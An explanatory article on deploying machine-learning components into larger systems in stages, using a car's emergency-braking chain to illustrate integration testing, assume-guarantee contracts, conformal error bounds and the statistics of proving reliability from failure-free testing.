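# Staged deployment of AI components into larger systems with verified interfaces

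## What it means to add AI components one at a time

Staged deployment means adding a new part to a larger system in steps and checking the result of each step before taking the next. Makers of cars, aircraft, robots and software services work this way to some degree. They test the part alone, then with simulated versions of the parts it will work with, then with the real ones. They then let it control a few live cases before it controls all of them.

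More and more of these parts are machine-learning models, programs that get their behaviour from training examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that they are harder to test because their outputs are hard to predict and a small change in the input can disrupt them. A computer-vision model may also have hundreds of millions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), most of which have no plain meaning. The department concludes that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components. Staging at least limits the harm from unexpected behaviour, since a model's mistakes damage nothing while it is steering a simulated car.

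### The parts of a braking system

A component is a part of a system that engineers can replace without rebuilding the rest. Its interface is everything that passes between it and the rest, including the data, their units and timing, confidence values, and error signals. If a sensor reports feet and the next part computes in metres, the interface is faulty even if both parts work correctly.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms with a simplified car. The law requires the car to brake by itself in an emergency. It must keep at least a set distance from the car in front in a set percentage of cases, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this with a set level of statistical confidence. Three sensors measure the gap. The radar's supplier guarantees a bounded error as long as the car ahead has a certain minimum width. The laser's supplier gives a similar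 guarantee for air free of rain, snow and other particles. The third sensor is a camera with a model that estimates the distance, and this model is the only learned component in the car. The car's makers believe it will work well in practice, but it comes with no guarantee. A median filter passes the middle of the three readings to a controller, which applies the brakes fully when the distance falls below a danger threshold that depends on the car's speed.

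Vin and colleagues describe an interface as four sets: inputs from other components, outputs to other components, sensor readings from the outside world, and actions on the outside world. The part of the controller that sets the throttle takes a distance and a speed as inputs, and its only output is a throttle value. Components can also contain other components. The three sensors and the filter make up a perception system, which an engineer may treat as one component or as four.

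The median filter determines how much the car depends on the learned part. Suppose the true gap is 20 metres, the radar reads 20.3, the laser reads 19.8 and the camera model gives 35. The median is 20.3. If the camera model instead gave 2, the median would be 19.8. Whenever the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some bound, so is the median, whatever the camera model outputs. Behind a wide car in clear air, the distance estimate is therefore safe even if nothing is known about the camera model. In snow, the laser's accuracy is no longer guaranteed. If the laser reads 34 and the camera model gives 35, the median is 34 and the car brakes far too late.

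A supplier's guarantee of this kind is a simple contract. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. Unlike the radar, the camera model has no contract. It is also a black box, meaning that engineers judge it only by its inputs and outputs.

The car as a whole runs in a closed loop, meaning that its outputs change its later inputs. When the car brakes, the gap to the car ahead shrinks more slowly, and the sensors then measure that changed gap. A recording of an earlier drive cannot reproduce this, because the recorded gap does not respond to the new controller's braking. To close the loop without a real road, engineers need a stand-in, a simulated or scripted substitute for a part that does not exist yet or is not yet connected. Programmers call a simple stand-in a stub or a mock.

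### All at once or one by one

The quickest way to build the car is to connect everything at once and drive it, which engineers call big-bang integration. In *System Integration*, an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, Snoderly, Faisandier and Jackson write that this approach is simple and needs no simulated parts, but makes faults hard to find. They would therefore reserve it for simple systems with few interactions and no technological risk. Anderson, Pezzè and Young call it "an extreme and desperate approach" in lecture slides on software testing.

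Suppose a team adds all the components at once, drives the finished car at a foam target, and sees it stop two metres too late. The braking chain has six parts (three sensors, a filter, a controller and the brakes) and five links between them, so the fault could be in any of at least eleven places, and may well be in more than one.

A team that works one part at a time starts with the controller and the brakes and feeds them a scripted list of distances. Once the car stops in time, the team adds the filter, feeds it three scripted streams of readings, and repeats the earlier tests before adding new ones. It then replaces the streams one at a time, first with the radar, then the laser, and finally the camera model. If the car first stops late after the camera model is added, the team starts by checking that model and its link to the filter. Perhaps each image takes a fifth of a second to process,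 and the filter has been mixing old camera distances with current radar ones.

Snoderly and colleagues point out that an error that appears when a part is added can come from the new part, from the interface, or from the assembly that was already there. The filter, for example, may have always mishandled missing values, and this went unnoticed because no scripted stream ever left a value out.

In clear weather behind a wide vehicle, this car's median discards a bad camera reading, so a faulty camera model can join the system and pass every test run in those conditions. The fault then appears weeks later, in snow, after the team has moved on to other parts. Adding components one at a time makes a fault traceable only if the test results at each step depend on the component just added. Here that means testing the camera model, when it is added, in snow and behind motorcycles, which the suppliers'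 guarantees don't cover.

Integrating components one by one takes more work at the start. Each missing part needs a simulator, and each addition needs new tests and regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Snoderly and colleagues warn that the test tools can take as long to develop as the system itself. They base their case for one-by-one integration on professional experience and offer no measured comparison of the two methods.

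### Which part goes first

Engineers usually choose to build either from the top down or from the bottom up. In the car, the controller is at the top because it uses the distance estimate. The filter is below it, and the sensors are at the bottom.

Top-down integration starts with the real controller and uses stubs in place of the components below it. A stub has the same interface as the component it replaces, according to the textbook *Software Engineering for Self-Directed Learners*. The stub for the perception system might return 30 metres, then 25, then 20. The team replaces the stubs with real modules and tests again at every replacement, as the course note *Integration testing* describes. Bottom-up integration starts with the sensors. The team puts test drivers above them, small programs that stand in for the missing filter and controller by requesting readings and recording the results.

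Top-down and bottom-up integration, which most projects mix, reveal different faults early. Top-down work finds flaws in the overall design first, as Snoderly and colleagues note, but it needs many stubs, and tests for the lowest-level parts are hard to define. In the car, it would soon reveal a danger threshold that leaves too little room to stop even when the distance estimates are perfect. Bottom-up work needs fewer simulators and makes test cases easy to write. It would soon reveal a camera model that misjudges distances at dusk, but the bad threshold would go unnoticed until near the end.

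Top-down tests have a further weakness when the bottom component is learned. A scripted stub returns clean, plausible numbers, but the real camera model will make errors that nobody thought to script, such as locking on to a road sign for half a second. A controller tested only with the stub has never been tested on those errors.

Snoderly and colleagues also describe adding parts in order of risk, starting with the most critical or most novel, which in this car would be the camera model. This seems to conflict with the Department of Defense's advice to connect an AI component only after the rest of the system is stable and the component has finished its stand-alone tests on realistic data. A team can do both by starting to test the camera model early, against stand-ins, and connecting it to the real car late.

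### The ladder of stages

The same neighbour can take several forms during a project. *System Integration How-To* (Muller, 2025) describes a spectrum from stubs through simulated subsystems to physical ones. The stages for the camera model are listed in order below.

| Stage | What happens | What is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component test | Engineers run the camera model on stored or synthetic images and compare its distances with the true ones. | The camera model, and the images if they come from real drives |
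| Full simulation | The model feeds the filter and controller of a simulated car in simulated traffic, so braking changes the next image. | The software |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The real device runs in real time against a simulation of everything around it. | The software and the car's computer, sometimes also sensors or brakes |
| Supervised live test | The car drives on a closed track with a safety driver, and the testers plan what it meets. | The whole car and the road; the testers stage the traffic |
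| Shadow running | The new model runs on live images in ordinary traffic. The team records its outputs, and the older system does the braking. | Everything except the new model's control |
| Canary release | The new model controls braking in a small share of cars, and the team can return to the old version. | Everything, in a few cars |
| Full use | The new model controls braking in every car, and the team keeps monitoring it. | Everything |

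A later stage can be more realistic in one respect and less realistic in another. Shadow running adds the real traffic that the closed track lacked, but it is open-loop again, because the new model's estimates don't affect what the camera records next. A model can therefore do well in shadow running and still do badly once the car brakes on its estimates and that braking changes its later inputs.

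The early stages exist because the later ones are slow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a similar sequence for military machines, from simulation to exercises with real operators. Simulation that runs faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios, but it relies on simplifying assumptions. Processor-in-the-loop testing, a later stage, is a kind of hardware-in-the-loop test that uses the real onboard computer to check whether decisions arrive in time. The final tests are the most accurate but far too expensive to repeat in large numbers.

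The department therefore recommends alternating between cheap simulations and expensive tests. Testers first run a large batch of simulations to find where the AI component begins to fail. They drop the conditions in which it clearly succeeds or fails, because they would learn little from testing there again, and run the expensive tests near the boundary. If the expensive results differ from the cheap ones, the cause is usually a wrong assumption in the simulation, which the testers fix before running the batch again. Then they add a component or widen the conditions and start a new cycle.

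### What the US Defense Department advises

The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued guidance on integration testing in April 2024, which the department summarises in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems. Integrating everything at once is daunting and error-prone, so CDAO recommends adding AI components iteratively and testing often. Testers should record how performance changes at each iteration, and repeat the model's tests if the results lead developers to retrain it. The tests should also cover conditions outside the training data, including changes to the hardware and software around the model, since even a dirty camera lens can make a model less effective.

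CDAO also tells testers to expect "intra-system emergence", which is unanticipated behaviour that appears when parts that each work alone are combined. The late-braking car with the slow camera is a mild example, since neither the camera model nor the filter shows the fault alone. CDAO adds that making several AI components in a system compatible may require training them together. This conflicts with the idea of a component, because if two models work well only after joint training, nobody can replace one without also changing the other.

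Newer documents have added to the 2024 guidance without replacing it, and CDAO still listed it as a resource on its web page *Testing and Evaluation* in July 2026. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) made part of the same approach binding for the Department of Defense's operational tests, which take place under realistic mission conditions. Testers must evaluate the AI model together with the other components and the people who use it, and they must characterise emergent behaviour. The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. The department's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to start with an isolated AI component, such as a target detector and its camera, then test assemblies, such as all the perception modules, and only then whole vehicles. It also cautions that integration testing is "necessary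 but not sufficient" for detecting every emergent behaviour, since some may arise only in complex real surroundings.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a team led by CDAO to complete a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 1, 2027. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon-testing and systems-engineering policies by the end of the year.

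This advice and regulation reflects what experienced testers believe will work. Whether it works for learned components depends on three empirical questions. Can anyone write a useful contract for a part like the camera model, whose makers guarantee nothing? Do guarantees about the parts imply a guarantee about the car when the parts affect one another in a closed loop? And do early-stage results predict later ones, so that a model that brakes well in simulation will also brake well in the snow?

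## Contracts between components: the theory

The radar in the braking car comes with a contract, but the camera model does not. Contract theory is the mathematics engineers can use to work out what must be true of the whole car if every part meets its contract, and when they can replace one part without retesting the others. Researchers developed it for conventional parts, whose makers can write down what the part does.

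### Assumptions and guarantees

Most later papers take their definitions from *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018). A behaviour is one complete history of everything that matters. In the car, that includes the true gap, the sensor readings, the estimate, the speed, the brake command and the weather at every moment of a drive. A component is the set of behaviours it allows. When engineers connect two components, only the behaviours that both allow remain.

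A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the assumptions hold and G is the set in which the guarantees hold. A component M satisfies the contract if every behaviour of M that lies in A also lies in G, which is written M ∩ A ⊆ G. The contract doesn't restrict M's behaviour outside A. For example, if the radar's contract assumes vehicles wider than motorcycles, then on a road full of motorcycles the radar satisfies the contract whatever it reads. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pacti* that datasheets already have this form, with a list of conditions, such as a temperature range and an input voltage, followed by a list of promises.

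Two contracts are enough to show how this works in the car (the numbers are invented):

- The perception system assumes that the car ahead is at least 1.5 metres wide and that the air is clear. It guarantees a distance estimate within 2 metres of the true gap.
- The controller assumes an estimate within 2 metres of the true gap. It guarantees full braking whenever the true gap is below the danger threshold.

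The controller can meet its guarantee by braking early. If the threshold is 20 metres and the estimate can be off by up to 2 metres, it brakes at any estimate up to 22. When the true gap is 19.5 metres, the estimate is at most 21.5, so the car brakes. Vin and colleagues build the same margin into their controller's contract, which requires full braking once the measured distance falls to the danger distance plus the permitted error.

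Composition turns the two contracts into one for the connected parts. The combined guarantee is simply both guarantees. The combined assumption is less obvious, because the controller's assumption is exactly what the perception system promises, and nobody outside needs to provide it. The general formula first rewrites each guarantee as "G holds or A fails", which changes nothing about which components satisfy the contract. The composed contract is then

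G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂).

The last term adds the behaviours in which one of the parts breaks its contract. This lets one part's promise satisfy the other's assumption, and it is harmless because parts that keep their contracts never produce these behaviours. In the car example, the resulting contract is that behind a wide vehicle in clear air, the car brakes fully whenever the gap is below the threshold. The 2-metre error no longer appears. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same rule for any number of parts and notes that the resulting contract is the strongest that follows from the parts' contracts alone.

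A closed loop can make this reasoning circular. Suppose hard braking tips the car's nose down and spoils the camera's view, so the perception system has to assume gentle braking, but the controller can guarantee gentle braking only if the perception system's estimates are accurate. Each guarantee then depends on the other. Pacti, a program that computes with contracts, does not accept such a pair. The usual solution is to reason through time, because the estimate at one moment depends on the braking a moment earlier. If both guarantees hold at the start, and each holds at the next moment whenever both have held so far, then they hold throughout. Engineers have to prove the second condition separately for each loop.

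### Replacing one part

A supplier now offers a new perception system. The team would like to install it without testing the controller again, which is safe if the new system's contract refines the old one. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose the new system works behind anything at least 1.2 metres wide, in clear air or light rain, and its estimate is within 1 metre of the true gap. Its assumptions are looser and its guarantee is tighter, so its contract refines the old one.

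The argument for the swap uses a few short lemmas that Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, set out:

1. Before the swap, the team has shown that the controller satisfies its contract, and that the composed contract is strong enough for the car's overall requirement.
2. The supplier shows that the new perception system satisfies the new contract.
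3. Take any drive in clear air behind a car at least 1.5 metres wide. It also meets the new, looser assumptions, so the estimate is within 1 metre of the true gap and therefore within 2. The new system satisfies the old contract as well.
4. Parts that satisfy their own contracts satisfy the composed contract once they are connected. The new perception system and the old controller therefore satisfy the same composed contract as before.
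5. That contract was already strong enough for the car, and it hasn't changed.

Only steps 2 and 3 required new work, and neither involved the controller. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) describes how companies can use this. A carmaker, for example, can split its requirement into two contracts, build one part and give the other contract to a supplier, knowing in advance that the parts will work together. A related operation, the quotient, derives the contract for a missing part from the requirement for the whole and the contract of the existing part. In the car, the team could use the quotient to work out how accurate the perception system has to be.

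There is little doubt about the mathematics. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, checked its core with Coq, a program that verifies proofs line by line. The difficulties are in the premises, especially step 2.

Refinement is also stricter than "better" in the everyday sense. A camera system with an error of half a metre by day and no guarantee at night does not refine a contract that covers both. Neither does one that has a tiny average error but is occasionally off by 5 metres. So a more accurate model can make the whole system worse, as happened in some of the experiments described later.

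### Adding probability

A realistic claim about a camera model is that it stays within 2 metres on at least 99% of drives, since no model will do so on every drive. Vin and colleagues use a rule to combine such claims. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If the perception system and the controller each break their contracts on at most 10 of 1,000 drives, at most 20 drives contain a failure, so both contracts hold on at least 980, or 98%. With ten parts at 99% each, up to 100 drives can contain a failure, and the guarantee for the whole system falls to 90%. A 99% guarantee for the whole system allows only 10 drives with a failure. If the ten parts share that allowance equally, each can fail on one drive in 1,000, so each must reach 99.9%. The team can also divide the allowance unequally,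 for example by giving the controller's share to the camera model if it can prove the controller correct.

This count does not assume that failures are independent. If two parts fail on the same drive, the count includes that drive twice, and the true result is better than the bound. For ten parts at 99%, the probability that all contracts hold is between 90%, if no two parts ever fail together, and 99%, if all ten always fail together. Independent failures would give 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so assuming independence would raise the 90% bound by less than half a percentage point.

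The bound is much weaker for unreliable parts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the bound for m parts drops to zero once their average reliability is 1 − 1/m or lower. Four parts that are each 75% reliable therefore have no guarantee, whereas multiplying their reliabilities would give 32%.

Independence matters more when parts back each other up. The car's median filter fails only if at least two of the three sensors are wrong at once. Multiplying the sensors' failure rates can understate that risk, because snow can blind the laser and the camera together. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a strong overlap of this kind in software, using 18,000 test missions in which one language-model agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same model, they both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Some of this overlap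 is expected, since the second agent works from the first one's output. But the link weakened when one of the agents ran a different model, so sharing a model accounts for part of it. If two cameras that back each other up each failed on 1% of drives, with the same overlap, they would fail together on about 0.95% of drives, compared with the 0.01% predicted by multiplying their failure rates.

Independence also matters when a team combines confidence levels. Nobody knows the true probability that the camera model keeps its contract, so the team estimates a lower bound from tests. An unusually easy batch of tests will make the bound too high. A confidence of 95% means that the method gives a correct bound in at least 95% of such test campaigns. Vin and colleagues multiply these levels, so two bounds at 95% give a combined confidence of about 90%, and ten give about 60%. They assume that the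 pieces of evidence are independent, which is different from assuming that the parts fail independently. A team that estimates both bounds from the same simulated drives breaks this assumption, because one easy batch makes both parts look good. That team can use the counting rule here too, which gives a combined confidence of exactly 90% for two bounds at 95% and 50% for ten.

Probabilistic contracts also weaken the argument for swapping parts. An ordinary contract covers every input that meets the assumptions, but a 99% contract holds only for a particular mix of inputs. Suppose the controller keeps its contract on 99% of drives with the old camera model. The new model may produce more of the inputs that the controller handles badly, in which case the 99% would no longer apply. Delahaye and Caillaud therefore allow one probabilistic contract to refine another only if both assume the same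 distribution for the random inputs they share. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise limit each of their reliability certificates to one mix of missions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of parts.

### What an interface contract can cover

The safety of the swap also depends on how complete the contract is. Suppose the perception contract requires each estimate to match the gap at the moment the camera took the image, but sets no limit on how long the estimate can take to arrive. A new system that takes half a second longer than the old one can still satisfy the contract. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by another 5 metres during that extra delay, so the controller works with an outdated distance. The car was safe with the old system because that system was fast, which the contract did not require.

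A contract for the camera model could contain clauses at several levels:

| Level | Example clause | How engineers can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data type | Each output is a positive number or the value "unknown". | A program checks every message. |
| Units and timing | The distance is in metres and arrives within 100 milliseconds of the image. | Timestamps show delays in use; a test at a known distance shows a wrong unit. |
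| Meaning | The distance is to the rear of the nearest vehicle in the car's own lane. | People compare outputs with labelled scenes. |
| Calibration of confidence | Of the ranges that the model gives with 95% confidence, 95% contain the true gap. | Testers collect statistics from many cases with known gaps. |
| Duty to report "unknown" | The model reports "unknown" if the lens is blocked, and on at most 1% of images in clear air. | Testers use spoiled images and count "unknown" answers on good ones. |

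A distance in feet passes the data-type check, just as one in metres does. The last clause needs its upper limit because a model that always answers "unknown" is never wrong. The clause also means that the filter and the controller need a rule for missing distances.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that cover all these levels for machines that include large general-purpose models. In its example, a perception component that outputs "pedestrian" should also pass on the evidence for that label, the place and time for which it is valid, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions under which the prediction is reliable. Otherwise the planner will treat a guess as a fact. If the reliability conditions fail, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded".

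They say that such a document records what engineers intend and gives them something to test, prove or monitor, but that writing it guarantees nothing. They also suggest that a language model could draft contracts, as long as other tools check the drafts. The contracts are mainly meant to combine guarantees about single parts into assurance for the whole system. They could also save work, because a team that retrains a model need not verify the whole system again if it can show that the new model satisfies the same contracts and interface obligations. This is the replacement argument from above, applied to learned parts. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not measure how often an update would pass this test or how much work it would save.

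*Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, from Schuler's doctoral project in Karlsruhe, describes a "seam contract" that applies wherever a rule-based part treats a model's output as a fact. The contract has a typed data format, a versioned set of rules and assumptions, a monitor that checks them in use, and a log of each decision. Schuler separates clauses that a monitor can check directly, such as the age of a message, from clauses that need statistics or offline tests, such as calibration. A new perception model may keep the same output format but make different errors or be confident at the wrong times, which a format check will not detect.

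The project has a design and an evaluation plan but no results yet. One planned measurement is the number of faults missed when a team retests only the parts the contract marks as affected. A low number would be direct evidence that the replacement argument works for learned parts.

### The specification problem

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can write down the guarantee that matters most. The camera model in the braking car outputs a distance, which another instrument can measure, but many perception models have to recognise things. A typical sample requirement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) is that, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. An engineer can replace "close" and "correct position" with numbers, but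 "pedestrian" is harder to specify. It is unclear, for example, whether it includes someone on a kick scooter or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van.

A dictionary definition would not specify the right answer for the model, because the model's input is a grid of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a formal specification needs a vocabulary of objects and properties, and that raw pixels do not fit such a language. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), the training data is the nearest thing to a specification, but it is not mathematically precise. Its labels give the right answer only for the pictures in that data.

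Some properties of a perception model can be stated exactly. Robustness, for example, requires that small changes to the pixels not change the output. But a model that misses a cyclist in one picture and in every slightly altered copy meets this requirement, even though its output is wrong.

The algebra still holds despite this objection. If the detector finds every pedestrian and the other parts satisfy their contracts, the car stops for every pedestrian. But "finds every pedestrian" has no formal specification, so nobody can prove that the detector does it, and testers can check it only against people's labels. A simulator seems to help, because the program records which of the objects it drew are pedestrians. This gives the contract an exact meaning for simulated streets, but leaves open whether the simulated pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough.

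The assumptions have the same problem. "Clear air" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian", so the distance model's assumption is vague even though its guarantee is precise.

### Bounding the error

One reply is to leave the picture out of the contract and specify only how wrong the output may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) accepts the objection ("we do not have specifications for the ML modules") and describes perception contracts as an answer. A perception contract is a deliberately loose description of the model, which allows every output the model gives in some range of conditions and others besides. Engineers replace the model with this description in the closed loop and try to prove that the system never leaves a set of safe states. If they succeed, the system is also safe with the real model, provided that the model's outputs stay within the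 description. Earlier researchers built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated aircraft landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

The needs of the whole system determine how much error is acceptable in a component. In the braking car, the 2-metre error limit came from the controller's safety margin, and no one had to define a vehicle in pixels to find it. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue that many safety cases for automated driving lack this step, so no argument connects the safety requirements for the whole vehicle to the evidence about its machine learning part. They offer a template for that argument.

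*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) works in the opposite direction. Its method learns from data to turn each output of a vision system into a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. In a test with a small drone, a controller that used these sets landed it safely on a pad despite the vision errors, while a baseline controller without them failed. This result is encouraging but covers only one vision system and one task.

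Error bounds work well when a model's estimate is slightly off, but poorly when the model misses an object altogether. If the camera model overlooks a motorcycle and reports the truck 60 metres beyond it, the error is 60 metres. A contract that allowed errors this large would make the car brake for almost every vehicle in sight. A tight contract excludes such errors, but then someone has to show that they don't occur, which again requires defining what counts as a vehicle. The bound also needs evidence, because one that holds on all the test data may not hold on next winter's roads.

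### Conformal prediction

Another reply is to derive the bound statistically, and conformal prediction is a standard method. The team collects n test cases in which it knows the true distance, records the model's error in each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, it takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, that is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, the next error will be at most 1.8 metres with probability at least 90%.

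The proof ranks the new case's error together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The method doesn't require knowing how the model works or assuming any shape for the error distribution. To reach the 99.9% required of each of the ten parts, though, the team needs at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest error among them.

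A single bound for all situations is often too loose. The camera model might be off by 6 metres at long range but only half a metre close up, where accuracy matters most. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state, and describes the bound as an "interface" between the neural network and the formal proof. In a test on mountain car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, this gave a narrower range of states the car might reach than bounds that depend only on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds an automatic search for the best way to divide up the states, and reports tighter results than earlier methods in two case studies. Zheng and colleagues cite this kind of bound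 as an example of what a contract for a learned part could contain.

Even a valid conformal bound holds at its stated rate only on average over all cases, so a 90% bound may hold for 95% of daytime images and 60% of images at dusk. The guarantee also covers only one new case at a time. If the car uses 100 images during an approach and each has a 99% bound, the counting rule gives no guarantee for the approach as a whole. The team can fix this by treating each approach as one case and recording its largest error, but it then needs 999 approaches, instead of 999 images, for a 99.9% bound.

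Exchangeability is harder to secure. Successive images from one drive are nearly copies of each other, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand separate cases. Drives recorded in summer are not exchangeable with drives in winter. In a closed loop, a controller that brakes differently from the one used during data collection also changes the images, because it puts the car in different positions. The team can make the contract formally correct by adding "live drives resemble the test drives" to its assumptions. But someone still has to notice when that assumption stops being true, and the camera model's outputs alone may not show it.

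## What testing from the outside can and cannot establish

When nobody can prove that the camera model keeps its contract, the team can still run it many times and count how often it fails. Counting failures requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so it works as well for a neural network as for a thermostat. Decades ago, engineers worked out how to calculate how much they could conclude about conventional software from tests that found no failures.

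### The arithmetic of clean runs

If a model breaks its contract on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. A model with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to produce such a record, so after 3,000 clean trials a team can rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence.

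Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Confidence of 99% requires 4.6/p trials. If one failure occurs, 95% confidence requires 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to self-driving cars, using American drivers' 2013 record as the benchmark. It assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The table lists its results between two other cases.

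| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean experience needed | Time for 100 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 failure per 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials | Depends on the trial |
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the human rate | 1.6 million miles | 1 month |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the human rate | 3.9 million miles | 2 months |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
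| At most 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

These are the best cases, because they assume no failures. If the cars do have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

The last row is a real requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. The rule excludes software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that it should include them. They also give a Bayesian version of the limit on what testing can establish. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ failure-free hours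 should put the chance of t more at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 99,000 is 1%.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to observe one failure in a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours, so the test would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

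They also checked two possible shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is redundancy. If two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the team would overestimate the pair's reliability by a factor of a thousand.

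### What a new version inherits

Test miles are direct evidence only about the version of the model that drove them. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to ordinary software. There is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability, so only a long run without failures after the repair can show that the program is at least as reliable as before. Retraining changes far more of a model than a typical repair changes of a program. Kalra and Paddock's fleet drives about 1.8 million miles a month, so a team that replaces its driving model every month tests each version for less than 1% of the 275 million miles needed. Larger fleets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Waymo, an operator of driverless taxis, announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles without a human driver, but the cars ran a series of software versions over those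 miles.

Throwing away the old version's record seems wasteful if the new version changes only modestly. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference to keep part of that record. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution for the assessor's beliefs before the test, and update it with the results. A complete prior is hard to justify, so the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system.

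Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, only that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 10% probability to a death rate just above that of human drivers. Reaching 95% confidence then means cutting the odds against the claim roughly by half, from 1:9 to 1:19, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million such miles, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation.

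Now the company replaces version A, which has driven those 69 million clean miles, with version B. The number of clean miles B needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

- If the assessor is certain, B needs none.
- At 99%, B needs about 19 million.
- At 80%, B needs about 170 million, more than A needed in the first place.

The last figure is less absurd than it looks, because A started with strong evidence of its own, while B has only its resemblance to A. An even longer clean record for A can also be counterproductive. Once A is almost certainly excellent, most of the remaining doubt is about whether B is excellent too, and A's miles cannot reduce that doubt.

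The transfer is fair only if both versions do the same job in the same environment and both records count the same events as failures. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) assumes the same job and environment. The belief that B is no worse needs its own evidence, such as side-by-side tests or an unchanged safety mechanism around the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple, verified mechanism catches most of the model's errors, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant while the model changes.

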